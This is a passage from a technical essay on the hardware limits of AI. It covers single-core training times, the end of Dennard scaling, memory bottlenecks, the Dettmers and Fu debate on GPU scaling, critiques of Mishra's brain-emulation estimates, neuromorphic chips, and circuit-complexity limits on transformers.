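| 10²¹ (Carlsmith: under 10% chance of needing more) | 3,200 years | 11 million years |

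Under the central estimate, the machine would take 11 years to hold a one-hour conversation. It would be of much use only if the lowest estimate were correct.

Language models are easier to run than this table suggests. A standard model does about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, so it needs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations per token. One core with enough memory would produce a token every 35 seconds and a 300-word answer in about four hours. If the model first wrote 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer would take more than a week.

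GPT-3 is well below human level, and developers rarely publish the sizes of today's leading models. But the example suggests that a single core could run a useful language model if the user accepts slow responses.

### Training on one core

A network has to process a huge number of examples before it is useful. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that takes about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train. A single core that could classify a picture in one second would take 32 years to train the network.

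Language models need far more operations. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026) gives figures for OpenAI's models from GPT-1 onwards. Our World in Data gives about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which is the highest estimate for any model in the database of the research institute Epoch AI.

| Model | Year | Operations in training | Time on one core |
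|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 57 years |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10²¹ | 16,000 years |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 8 million years |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 million years |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 3 billion years |

One core would take about 320 million years to perform 10²⁶ operations. xAI's Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed that number of operations, in February 2025.

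These figures are uncertain, but not by enough to make a single core practical. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch AI's least certain estimates could be off by a factor of 31 in either direction. If the figure for GPT-6 Astra were 31 times too high, the run would still take one core almost 100 million years. The true record may also be higher, because about half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no estimate.

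Epoch AI expects, for economic reasons, that training runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile. In nine months, one core does about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly a seventy-fifth of what GPT-1 needed. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs every month. Matching that rate would take about 18 billion single cores.

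### Why cores stopped getting faster

Waiting for a faster computer helps less than it once did, because clock speeds have risen much more slowly since about 2004. Intel's 486 processor ran at 25 MHz in 1989, and by 2004 the company was selling a Pentium 4 that ran at 3.8 GHz, about 150 times as fast. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts, only 1.6 times as fast as the Pentium 4. At the earlier rate of growth, it would have reached about 3,000 GHz.

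The earlier progress depended on a pattern called Dennard scaling, after the engineer Robert Dennard, who described it with colleagues at IBM in 1974. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. Suppose engineers halve every dimension of the transistor and halve the voltage too. C falls to a half and V² to a quarter, and the smaller transistor can switch twice as often. Its power is therefore ½ × ¼ × 2 = ¼ of what it was. Four times as many transistors now fit in the same area, so the chip runs twice as fast without getting any hotter.

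In the mid-2000s engineers could no longer keep lowering the supply voltage, because transistors leak current even when they are off. The leak grows about tenfold each time the voltage at which a transistor turns on is lowered by roughly a tenth of a volt. If the supply voltage stays the same, a transistor with half the dimensions and twice the speed uses as much power as before. Four times as many fit in the same area, so the chip produces four times as much heat.

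Intel cancelled its planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 in 2004 and began selling chips with two cores the next year. Transistors kept shrinking, but manufacturers used the extra ones they could fit on a chip mainly to do more things at once. Jacob Cannell, a researcher whom Byrnes quotes, calls this a second phase of Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip), in which nearly all the gains in GPUs went into parallelism.

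Better cooling or new materials might allow somewhat faster cores. Dennard scaling applied to silicon transistors, so its end doesn't rule out a much faster sequential machine made from something else.

### The speed-of-light limit

The speed of light restricts every material. A machine that did 10¹⁵ steps a second, one after another, would have 10⁻¹⁵ seconds for each. In that time light travels

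3 × 10⁸ metres per second ÷ 10¹⁵ steps per second = 3 × 10⁻⁷ metres per step,

or 0.3 micrometres, about a twenty-fifth of the width of a red blood cell.

If a step needs a number from memory, a request has to travel to the memory and the number has to travel back, so the memory must lie within 0.15 micrometres of the processor. A ball of silicon with that radius contains about 700 million atoms. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, then raised this to 100 gigabytes after considering people who have memorised thousands of books. Even 10 gigabytes is 80 billion bits, over a hundred times the number of atoms in the ball, so a memory with the brain's capacity could not fit.

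We can also reverse the calculation to find the fastest speed that a given amount of memory allows. Suppose each bit occupies a cube 10 nanometres wide, a far higher density than any memory on sale. A ball holding 100 gigabytes then has a radius of about 58 micrometres, and light takes about 4 × 10⁻¹³ seconds to travel that distance and back. This allows about 2.6 × 10¹² steps a second. If the memory instead holds one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, the radius is ten times larger and the limit falls to 2.6 × 10¹¹ steps a second. At these speeds, the machine would be 400 to 4,000 times slower than a brain that does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

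The derivation assumes that every step has to wait for a number that could be anywhere in memory. This is too pessimistic for most programs, which can keep the numbers they use often close to the processor. A neural network also uses its parameters in a predictable order, so the memory could send them before the processor needs them. This would avoid the wait, but the machine would no longer be strictly sequential, because it would be fetching and calculating at the same time.

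In other ways the derivation is too generous. It assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum and that memory responds instantly, and neither is true of real chips. Even if every number were already at the processor, each operation would have to finish in 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, while the fastest experimental transistors take about 10⁻¹² seconds per cycle.

A parallel machine avoids the problem because it doesn't need such short steps. A GPU running at 2 GHz can reach 10¹⁵ operations a second by doing 500,000 in each clock cycle, during which light travels 15 centimetres. By Brent's bound, this works as long as the computation's longest chain of dependent steps is short compared with its total number of operations.

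### How much could a better algorithm help?

A strictly sequential machine has a practical limit, which is much lower for learning than for running a finished program. Even at 2.6 × 10¹² steps a second, repeating GPT-6 Astra's training would take over 11 million years. The machine could still run a model trained on GPUs, just as the Commodore 64 ran a transformer trained on a modern computer. But nobody could have trained a large model without parallel machines.

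This assumes today's training methods. Fitting GPT-6 Astra's training into nine months on one core would require cutting the number of operations by a factor of about 4 billion.

People are evidence that learning can take much less computation. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs about 6 × 10²³ operations in the first 20 years of life, roughly 1,500 times fewer than GPT-6 Astra needed. One core would still take 2 million years to perform them. If the brain does only 10¹¹ FLOP/s, the lowest estimate in the table, one core would take 200 years. So a program that learned as efficiently as a brain would probably not be enough, unless the brain's work can be done with very little computation.

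A system designed for science or programming might need much less computation than the brain, because evolution had almost no time to adapt the brain to these tasks. Chess offers some support for this. Christiano has argued that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play chess far better than any person. In a rough check, Byrnes estimated that a superhuman chess network has under 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. However, chess is a much narrower task than science, and its rules never change.

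Algorithms have also been improving quickly. OpenAI found that the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold in seven years. At that pace, a 4-billion-fold reduction would take about 41 years. The price of running language models at a fixed level of performance has fallen even faster, by 9 to 900 times a year, according to Epoch AI. But that figure is for running models, not training them, and some of the drop comes from cheaper chips.

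Such trends may not continue for another factor of a billion, because the first improvements to a method are often the easiest. Developers have also used efficiency gains to train better models instead of ones that need less computation, and the computation used for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Byrnes's own main doubt is that researchers may miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and have to compensate with much more computation.

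The human comparison may also be too favourable, because a baby starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. Byrnes doubts that this starting design is very complicated, and thinks a small team of programmers could reproduce it by trial and error. If that is wrong, the total should include some of the computation that evolution did.

Some extreme claims run into basic limits on speed and memory. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. By Moravec's figures, an eye delivers 10 million image points a second. An early 286 ran at roughly that many cycles a second, so it would have about one cycle for each point and none for any other processing. It could also address only 16 megabytes of memory, which Byrnes suspects is too little to hold the knowledge needed to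 cope with the world.

No similar argument rules out learning on a modern core. At 10 million bits a second, an eye sends the brain about 6 × 10¹⁵ bits in 20 years. A core doing one operation per bit could process them all in about a week. Any real learning method would need far more operations than that, but nobody has proved how many more.

Finding such a method might itself require parallel machines, because researchers usually have to try an idea at scale to learn whether it works. Dettmers (2015) notes that sound ideas for neural networks from the 1990s had to wait for GPUs. A better algorithm would also help the owners of parallel machines. A training run that took one core nine months would take the Microsoft site about a thousandth of a second, unless many of its steps had to run one after another.

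## Does moving data between memory and processor cap what today's chips can do?

On today's chips, fetching a number from memory usually takes more time and energy than doing arithmetic with it. This makes AI slower and more expensive, but nobody has shown that it keeps AI below human level. These chips are conventional hardware, but most are GPUs, so they are sequential only in the loose sense.

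### Backus's bottleneck

In a 1978 paper, John Backus, who led the IBM team that created the programming language Fortran, called the connection between a computer's processor and its memory the von Neumann bottleneck. *Introduction -- von Neumann vs. Functional* quotes his description of a computer as a processor, a memory and a "connecting tube" that carries one word at a time between them. (A word is a fixed number of binary digits, 64 in most current computers.) A program has to change the contents of the memory by sending single words back and forth through this tube.

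Backus (1982), in *Function-level computing*, complained that the bottleneck between memory and processor prevents parallel operation, but worried even more about its effect on programming languages. Suppose a shop totals a bill with prices of 1, 2 and 3 and quantities of 4, 5 and 6. A conventional program sets the total to 0, then adds 1 × 4, 2 × 5 and 3 × 6 in turn, storing the new total each time. A program in Backus's preferred style pairs up the two lists, multiplies every pair and adds the results. Both programs give 32, but Backus's doesn't fix the order of the multiplications, so a parallel machine can do them all at once.

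Backus also described a machine for such programs, designed by Gyula Mago at the University of North Carolina. Its processors form a tree, each with its own small memory. To divide the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 by the sum of their squares, four processors at the bottom of the tree calculate 1, 4, 9 and 16. The two above them add these in pairs to get 5 and 25, and the one at the top adds those to get 30. The 30 then travels back down, and each bottom processor divides its own number by it. Mago imagined machines with up to a million processors.

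The AI pioneer John McCarthy doubted that a new style of programming would solve the bottleneck between memory and processor. In *Random Remarks on "Can programming be liberated from the von Neumann style?"* (1978), he wrote that parallelism solves it, and that people can write parallel programs in either the old style or a new one. His view has held up well, since GPUs are highly parallel and people mostly program them in fairly ordinary languages.

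A parallel chip needs more numbers at once than a sequential one, so its memory has to supply them faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the computing speed of AI chips doubled about every 2.3 years, while memory improved more slowly. Engineers call this gap the memory wall.

### What it costs to fetch a number

Mark Horowitz, an engineer at Stanford University, published a widely used set of energy figures in 2014. On the chips he considered, multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a total took about 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Reading 64 bits from a separate memory chip took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, or 325 to 650 for each 16-bit number. So fetching a number took at least 200 times as much energy as using it. Newer chips need less energy for both, but fetching still takes much more.

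GPUs avoid much of this data movement by using each number many times before discarding it. Suppose a layer of a neural network has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and therefore a million weights. Processing one token takes a million multiplications, each followed by an addition. If moving a number to or from memory takes 400 picojoules, fetching the weights takes 400 microjoules. Moving the 2,000 inputs and outputs takes 0.8 microjoules, and the arithmetic takes 1.5 microjoules.

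If the chip processes several tokens together, it has to fetch the weights only once for all of them. The table gives the energy per token in microjoules.

| Tokens processed together | Fetching weights | Moving inputs and outputs | Arithmetic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 402.3 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 42.3 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

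With 1,000 tokens, each one takes about 1/150 as much energy as a token processed alone.

The table leaves out the energy for moving numbers around inside the chip, which engineers can also reduce. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, describes how Google did this in its AI chips, called TPUs. A TPU has a grid of 256 × 256 simple units that each multiply and add. A number enters at the edge of the grid and passes from one unit to the next, so many units can use it without another trip to memory. Jouppi says this lets the chip use each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead of each calculation more than tenfold.

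Training suits this method because developers can process huge numbers of tokens together. Generating text is harder, because a model has to finish one token before it can start the next. For example, NVIDIA's H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, which can deliver 3.35 terabytes a second. A model with 70 billion one-byte parameters just fits. To produce a token for a single user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes, so it can produce at most 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens a second. At two operations per parameter, that is about 7 × 10¹² operations a second, or 0.3% of the chip's peak speed for 8-bit numbers, so the arithmetic units are idle almost all the time.

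Companies reduce this waste by serving many users at once, so that each weight they fetch contributes to many replies. But the model also stores intermediate results for each conversation, called the key-value cache, which other conversations usually can't use. Long conversations therefore still require a lot of data movement, even on a busy system.

In this example, the bottleneck limits how fast the model can reply and makes its replies cost more. It doesn't affect which replies the model can produce, and 48 tokens a second is still several times faster than most people read.

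### Has hardware stopped improving?

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks physical limits will soon stop AI from progressing much further. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that useful computation has to bring distant pieces of information together, and that the resources this takes grow with the square of the distance. Processors keep numbers they may need soon in small stores called caches, and the larger caches are slower because they are farther from the arithmetic units. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but help much less with moving data. According to Dettmers, engineers could easily build a chip that did 10¹⁹ operations a second, but no memory could supply it with numbers fast enough.

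The delay in a plain wire does grow with the square of its length, because resistance and capacitance both grow with length. But chip designers put amplifiers along long wires, which makes the delay roughly proportional to length. Distance therefore still matters, but less than Dettmers suggests.

Dettmers combines this with an argument about cost. Steady improvement in AI takes exponentially more computation. GPUs used to get exponentially better too, which kept the cost under control. Dettmers says they peaked in performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from one-off features, such as circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and 16-bit, 8-bit and then 4-bit number formats. Dettmers expects that improvements in how companies connect chips will run out in 2026 or 2027, and that scaling will last one or two more years.

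Figures on chip prices contradict the claim about 2018. Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of newly bought AI chips rose about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025. It measures performance as the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not count as an improvement. NVIDIA's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offers 3.7 times as much performance per dollar as its A100 from 2020 and about 37 times as much as its P100 from 2016.

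Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300. Someone looking only at the slow period might have concluded that GPUs had stopped improving.

These are peak figures, so Dettmers could reply that memory can't supply data fast enough for the chips to reach them. Figures for Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation, give some support to both sides. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports that each Rubin GPU can read 22 terabytes a second from memory, 6.6 times as much as an H100. NVIDIA's figures for a site with 40,000 of these GPUs work out to about 4 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second per GPU, four times as many as an H100. So memory speed has grown faster than 16-bit arithmetic speed.

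But Rubin's main selling point is 4-bit arithmetic, at 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. To keep a Rubin GPU fully busy at that speed, a program would have to use each 4-bit weight about 570 times per fetch from memory, compared with about 300 times for 8-bit weights on an H100. In the fastest formats, memory has therefore fallen further behind arithmetic.

Dettmers is also right that shorter number formats will run out. After 4 bits, designers can halve the length only twice more before each number is a single bit. But this limit doesn't rule out other improvements. Dettmers describes matrix circuits and faster memory as one-off features, but each made chips better, and past inventions don't show that there will be no more.

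Even if chips keep improving, the argument about cost has some force. If training computation keeps growing about 4.3-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, spending has to grow 4.3 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 2.9-fold a year, or about 24-fold in three years. No company can sustain that for long. But if spending stopped growing, better chips would still increase the available computation by about half every year, so progress from scaling would slow a lot but not stop.

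Models released since the essay have not shown the plateau that Dettmers suspected. GPT-6 Astra, which had a record training run, came out nine months after the essay, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later. Dettmers allowed for scaling to continue into 2027, so the prediction of when it will end could still be right.

### How much capacity is idle?

Dettmers appeared with a critic, Dan Fu of the University of California, San Diego, on the MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Fu also leads a team at the AI company Together AI that writes kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs. In his reply, summarised in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu accepts that there are physical constraints but says current systems are far from reaching them.

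Fu's main evidence is that models often use only about 20% of a chip's peak arithmetic capacity in training, and under 10% when people run the finished model. The training figure is plausible. The Information reported that xAI was getting only about 11% of peak from its roughly 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs, according to someone who had seen an internal memo.

Even perfect software could only raise chip utilization from 20% to 100%, a fivefold gain. Training computation usually grows 4.3-fold a year, so that gain equals about 13 months of growth. Real programs never reach 100%, so better software would delay a slowdown by less than 13 months. But this gain could add to those from better chips, and 4-bit training, which Fu also recommends, could add more.

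Low utilisation is harder to fix when people use the finished model. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* explains that memory usually limits text generation, so its use of the arithmetic units is naturally low. Much of the idle capacity could be used only if data arrived faster. Better software still sometimes helps. In one SemiAnalysis example, a model's output per GPU on an AMD chip rose 110-fold in 26 days. Gains this large mean that the early software was very poor, so they are unlikely to continue.

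Fu also says that AI agents, guided by a person, can now write high-performance kernels. If so, AI can help reduce waste in the hardware it runs on, though no kernel can exceed the chip's peak performance.

Fu also argues that models lag behind the hardware, because developers trained the models available in late 2025 on older chips. Epoch AI's sales figures support this. The GB200 and GB300 made up 20% of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later. Companies also need time to install the chips and train a model on them.

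*Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* suggests another cause of delay. A developer can't offer a much larger flagship model to all its users until it has enough of the new chips to run it. The first chips may therefore go into training while the public keeps using a model designed for the previous generation.

Dettmers and Fu mostly disagree about how fast progress will be. Fu has the better case for the next few years, since idle capacity and newer chips were both available when Dettmers wrote. But neither of these resources can sustain growth indefinitely, so Dettmers's worry about rising costs will remain once companies have used up both.

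### Mishra's three barriers

*The Dimensionality Gap* (Mishra, 2026) identifies three barriers to emulating a human brain neuron by neuron on conventional hardware: communication, memory speed and energy. Mishra presents them as minimum requirements for emulation and says they don't prove it impossible. Mishra also accepts that AI may not need to emulate a brain, and that emulating one may not be enough for human-level AI.

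The communication barrier comes from the shape of chips. Suppose 64 neurons form a cube, four along each side, and each is connected to its neighbours. Cutting the cube in half breaks 16 connections. If the same neurons form a flat square, eight along each side, cutting it in half breaks only 8, so the two halves of the cube can exchange twice as much information at once. In general, the cube's advantage for N neurons grows in proportion to N^(2/3) ÷ N^(1/2) = N^(1/6). The brain is three-dimensional and chips are nearly flat, so a chip must send some of the brain's traffic through fewer connections.

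For 86 billion neurons, N^(1/6) is about 66, but Mishra gives 660. Multiplying 660 by 7,000 connections per neuron gives 4.6 million extra data movements per step, when the result should be about 460,000.

Mishra then makes a larger mistake. The paper derives the number of data movements for the whole network but treats it as the number for each neuron. It multiplies this by 10 billion neuron firings a second to get 4.6 × 10¹⁶ movements a second, far more than the 10¹² or so that Mishra says a GPU can make. If the corrected figure applies to the whole network, 1,000 steps a second would need only about 5 × 10⁸ movements. Neither total is reliable, because the formula describes how the number of movements grows but leaves out constant factors.

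Also, the geometry applies to a single flat chip, whereas a data centre connects many chips with cables running in all directions. Jouppi reports that three quarters of workloads scaled with 99% efficiency on up to about 3,000 TPUs. Engineers can therefore connect flat chips efficiently for a lot of AI work, though brain emulations might involve much more long-distance traffic than these workloads.

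For the memory barrier, Mishra assumes that each neuron fires once a second and sends a signal to 7,000 others. Updating each connection means reading a 4-byte weight and writing a 4-byte result, so the emulation must move

8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 1 firing a second × 7,000 connections × 8 bytes ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁵ bytes a second.

This calculation is right, and the emulation would need about 1,400 times the memory speed of an H100. But that compares a whole brain with a single GPU. NVIDIA's design for a site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs has a total memory speed of about 8 × 10¹⁷ bytes a second, over 160 times what Mishra's emulation needs. Mishra points out that GPUs reach only 1% to 10% of their peak memory speed when the data are scattered, but even at 1% the site would have enough.

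For the energy barrier, Mishra assumes that the brain does 10¹⁴ operations a second and that an H100 needs 60 picojoules for each, which gives 6 kilowatts. The 60 picojoules come from dividing the chip's 700 watts by 10¹³ operations a second. But NVIDIA's published speed for 16-bit arithmetic is about 10¹⁵ operations a second, excluding a doubling that applies only when the chip can skip half the weights. At that speed, the chip uses 0.7 picojoules per operation, or 1.4 for a multiplication and an addition. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, gives the same efficiency for the H100. Mishra's figure is about 40 times too high for arithmetic. At 1.4 picojoules, the total is 140 watts.

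However, arithmetic would account for only a small part of the power used. To move 4.8 × 10¹⁵ bytes a second, an emulation needs about 1,400 H100s, which together draw a megawatt. That is 50,000 times the brain's 20 watts, and it assumes the memory always runs at full speed. At a tenth of that speed, the emulation would need ten megawatts. Mishra's abstract gives 6 megawatts, which is a reasonable figure, but the calculations in the paper come to only 60 kilowatts, which leaves a factor of 100 unexplained.

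Mishra is right that emulating a brain on GPUs would waste a lot of energy. Mishra also estimates that it would take 10,000 to 1,000,000 GPUs and calls this impractical, but xAI already had a number of GPUs within that range. The larger obstacle is that nobody knows enough about the brain to write the emulation program.

### How large is the energy gap?

Mishra puts the gap between brains and GPUs at 300 times per operation. Jung, Kalcher and colleagues (2023), in *Neuromorphic Computing*, put the gap between brains and supercomputers at about a hundred million times.

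Most of the disagreement comes from the estimates for the brain. Researchers can't measure the energy of a brain's "operation", so they divide the brain's 20 watts by the number of operations they think it does each second. If they assume ten times as many operations, each one seems to use a tenth of the energy. The table compares the results with an H100 at its peak, treating every kind of operation as one FLOP.

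| Assumed brain speed (operations a second) | Brain's energy per operation (picojoules) | H100's energy ÷ brain's energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Carlsmith's low end) | 2 | 0.35 |
| 10¹⁴ (Mishra) | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central figure) | 0.02 | 35 |
| 10¹⁷ (Carlsmith's high end) | 0.0002 | 3,500 |
| 10¹⁸ (Jung and colleagues) | 0.00002 | 35,000 |

If the lowest estimate is correct, an H100 already uses less energy per operation than a brain.

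The rest of the difference comes from the energy figure for chips. Jung and colleagues use 100 picojoules per operation for the best supercomputers, about 140 times the H100's figure. They give less than a millionth of a picojoule for the brain, but dividing 20 watts by their own 10¹⁸ operations a second gives 20 millionths. By their figures, the gap is therefore a factor of 5 million, not 100 million.

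Peak figures overstate how efficiently chips run in use. At 20% utilisation, an H100 drawing full power would need five times as much energy for each useful operation as its peak figure implies. But Rahman found that leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, which would close even a 300-fold gap in 17 years. Mishra assumes 15% a year and gets about 40 years.

We can compare the total energy a brain and a model use to learn without counting the brain's operations. At the H100's peak efficiency, the operations in GPT-6 Astra's training would take about 185 gigawatt-hours. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, over 50,000 times less. The true figure for the model depends on which chips it was trained on and how fully they were used, but the brain clearly learns on far less energy. The gap is smaller if we divide the training energy among everyone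 who can use the model, since a company trains it once and can then copy it.

Jung and colleagues suggest that the construction of conventional computers, which differs from the brain's, "may limit their ability to achieve human-like intelligence". Their evidence supports a limit on efficiency rather than on intelligence. Energy limits also matter less to a data centre than to a body. Dettmers argues that human brains can't get any bigger because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food to support both her own brain and a larger one in the fetus. By contrast, NVIDIA's site with 40,000 GPUs would draw 100 megawatts, as much as five million brains.

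### What brain-like chips have achieved

Brain-like chips are designed to save energy by keeping memory next to the processing units, and most stay idle until a signal, called a spike, arrives. The best-known results come from Intel's Loihi 2, which has up to a million artificial neurons, and IBM's NorthPole. A research group in China has trained SpikingBrain, a pair of language models whose units communicate by spikes.

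| System | Task | Size | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 (2025) | Generating text | 370 million parameters | Up to three times as fast as a transformer on a small GPU, with half the energy |
| Hala Point (2024) | Running a test network | 1.15 billion neurons on 1,152 Loihi 2 chips | Over 15 trillion 8-bit operations a second per watt |
| NorthPole (2023) | Labelling photographs | One chip | 25 times as many pictures per joule as a GPU with similar transistors |
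| NorthPole (2024) | Generating text | 3 billion parameters on 16 chips | 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts |
| SpikingBrain (2025) | Generating text | 7 billion and 76 billion parameters | About 69% of signals absent in the smaller model, which could save energy on suitable chips |

Hala Point, which Intel installed at Sandia National Laboratories, is the largest of these machines and uses up to 2,600 watts. Its efficiency is about five times an H100's peak for 8-bit numbers, and about twice that of NVIDIA's Rubin site. But Intel measured this on a network that received random noise, after removing nine tenths of the connections and keeping only about a tenth of the units active. Intel's figure also counts operations the machine could skip. The result shows how well the chip exploits inactivity, but it doesn't show that Hala Point can do anything intelligent. The machine has 128 billion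 synapses, about a thousandth as many as a brain.

NorthPole has the most impressive results on useful tasks, though it is only partly brain-like. It keeps its memory beside its processing units but runs ordinary neural networks without spikes. In the language test, it used about 24 millijoules per token, or 4 picojoules per operation, while an H100 at its peak efficiency uses 0.7 picojoules per operation. But a GPU approaches its peak only when it processes large batches, and the IBM researchers wanted each user to get a new token within a millisecond. NorthPole produced 73 times as many tokens per joule as the fastest-responding GPU they considered.

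Each NorthPole chip has only about 200 megabytes of memory, and the design works best when the whole model fits on the chips. A model with a trillion 4-bit parameters would need about 2,500 of them. NorthPole also can't train networks, so developers have to train them on other hardware.

The Loihi 2 result is harder to interpret because the two chips ran different kinds of models. The model on Loihi 2 avoids most matrix multiplication, so some of the saving may come from the model rather than the chip. The other chip was also a small GPU designed for devices such as robots. Brain-like hardware doesn't always save energy even on models of the brain, as the tests of SpiNNaker on a simulated patch of cortex showed.

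SpikingBrain describes models that were trained on GPUs, starting from an existing transformer. It reports that the smaller model responded to an input of 4 million tokens over 100 times sooner than a standard transformer. This gain came from a way of relating distant parts of the text that needs less computation, and it appeared on GPUs, so ideas from brain research can help conventional hardware too.

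None of these systems has shown an ability that conventional hardware lacks. The results are about speed and energy, and a GPU could run any of these networks, though often less efficiently. Jung and colleagues say that spiking systems have an advantage because they can use the timing of signals as information, but ordinary programs can track timing too, and GPUs regularly simulate spiking networks.

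Chips that use light might save more. According to Jung and colleagues, an artificial neuron made from a laser can send spikes half a billionth of a second apart, while a real neuron takes milliseconds. Mishra proposes using light for long-distance signals between stacked layers of brain-like circuits. The first machine proposed, which nobody has built, would have a billion neurons and use at most 500 watts. Mishra acknowledges that current light-based systems keep their weights in electronic memory, so converting between light and electricity creates another bottleneck.

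Lower energy use could still determine what a machine can do in practice. A small drone or a medical implant can't carry a 700-watt GPU, and may not be able to wait for a reply from a data centre. If a brain-like chip could run the necessary network on a watt or two, such a device could do things it otherwise couldn't. A company that wants to run an AI scientist in a data centre can instead pay for more electricity.

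## Can a machine be too parallel to reason well?

An AI model that has to answer immediately can be too parallel to reason well, because it takes the same number of sequential steps however long the problem is. Letting the model write out its working removes this limit. Connectionists had the opposite complaint about computers, that they did too little in parallel.

"Serial" here describes a computation in which each step needs the result of the previous one. It does not refer to a type of chip. A strictly sequential machine and a GPU can both follow a chain of steps of any length.

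### Which problems resist parallel machines?

Computer scientists classify problems by the size and depth of the circuits (networks of simple gates) that could solve them. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. In the first four classes below, the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length n.

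| Class | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Fixed depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates | Checking whether any digit is 1 |
| TC0 | Fixed depth, with majority gates too | Multiplying two long numbers |
| NC1 | Depth that grows with log n, with two inputs per gate | Combining a list of shuffles of five objects |
| TC (also called NC) | Depth that grows with a fixed power of log n | Pairing people off with willing partners |
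| P | Anything one processor can do in a number of steps that grows with a fixed power of n | Working out the output of a given circuit |

Each class contains the ones above it. For an input of a million digits, log n is about 20, so a circuit whose depth grows with the square of log n has roughly 400 levels, far fewer than the number of digits.

The last example in the table, the circuit value problem, is P-complete. If any P-complete problem had a TC circuit, every problem in P would have one. Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC, so the P-complete problems are inherently serial unless TC and P are equal.

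Nearly all experts think that TC0 is smaller than NC1 and that TC is smaller than P, but apparently neither has been proved. The proven results are much weaker. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model has given the first proof that a problem of this general kind needs more gates than any fixed multiple of n. To prove that a problem is outside TC, someone would have to rule out every shallow circuit whose number of gates is n², n³ or any other fixed power of n.

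Expert opinion is good evidence, but it has been wrong recently. Many researchers assumed that certain logic puzzles take exponentially many steps to solve, but Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, reports a proof that this "Exponential Time Hypothesis" is false. Researchers also thought the pairing problem in the table might be hard to parallelise. That question had been open since the 1980s when five researchers placed the problem in NC in June 2026 (Aaronson, 2026, *Bipartite matching is in NC!*). But fast parallel methods that use random choices were already known for it, and nobody had shown it to be P-complete. There is much stronger evidence that the circuit value problem is serial, because a parallel method for it would give parallel methods for thousands of other problems.

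### What a single pass can do

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. In each layer, it mixes every token's list with those of earlier tokens in a weighted average, then transforms each list separately. It does this for all the tokens at once, and each model has a fixed number of layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that such a pass can solve only problems in TC0. They assume that the numbers inside the model have at most a fixed multiple of log n digits, which allows more precision than real models use. A circuit with majority gates can add, multiply and compare such numbers in a fixed depth, even when adding thousands of them, so a model with a fixed number of layers also has a fixed depth. The theorem holds for any weights, so better training can't get around this limit.

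The limit comes from the feature that makes transformers quick to train. During training, the model already has the complete text, so it can predict every next token at once. Liu and colleagues describe a model with 96 layers and a passage of 32,768 tokens. Training on the passage takes 96 steps in a row, one per layer, whereas writing it takes 96 × 32,768, or about 3.1 million. Recurrent neural networks, an older type of model, read one token at a time and update a memory after each. They need at least 32,768 steps in a row to read the passage, which makes training slow on a GPU.

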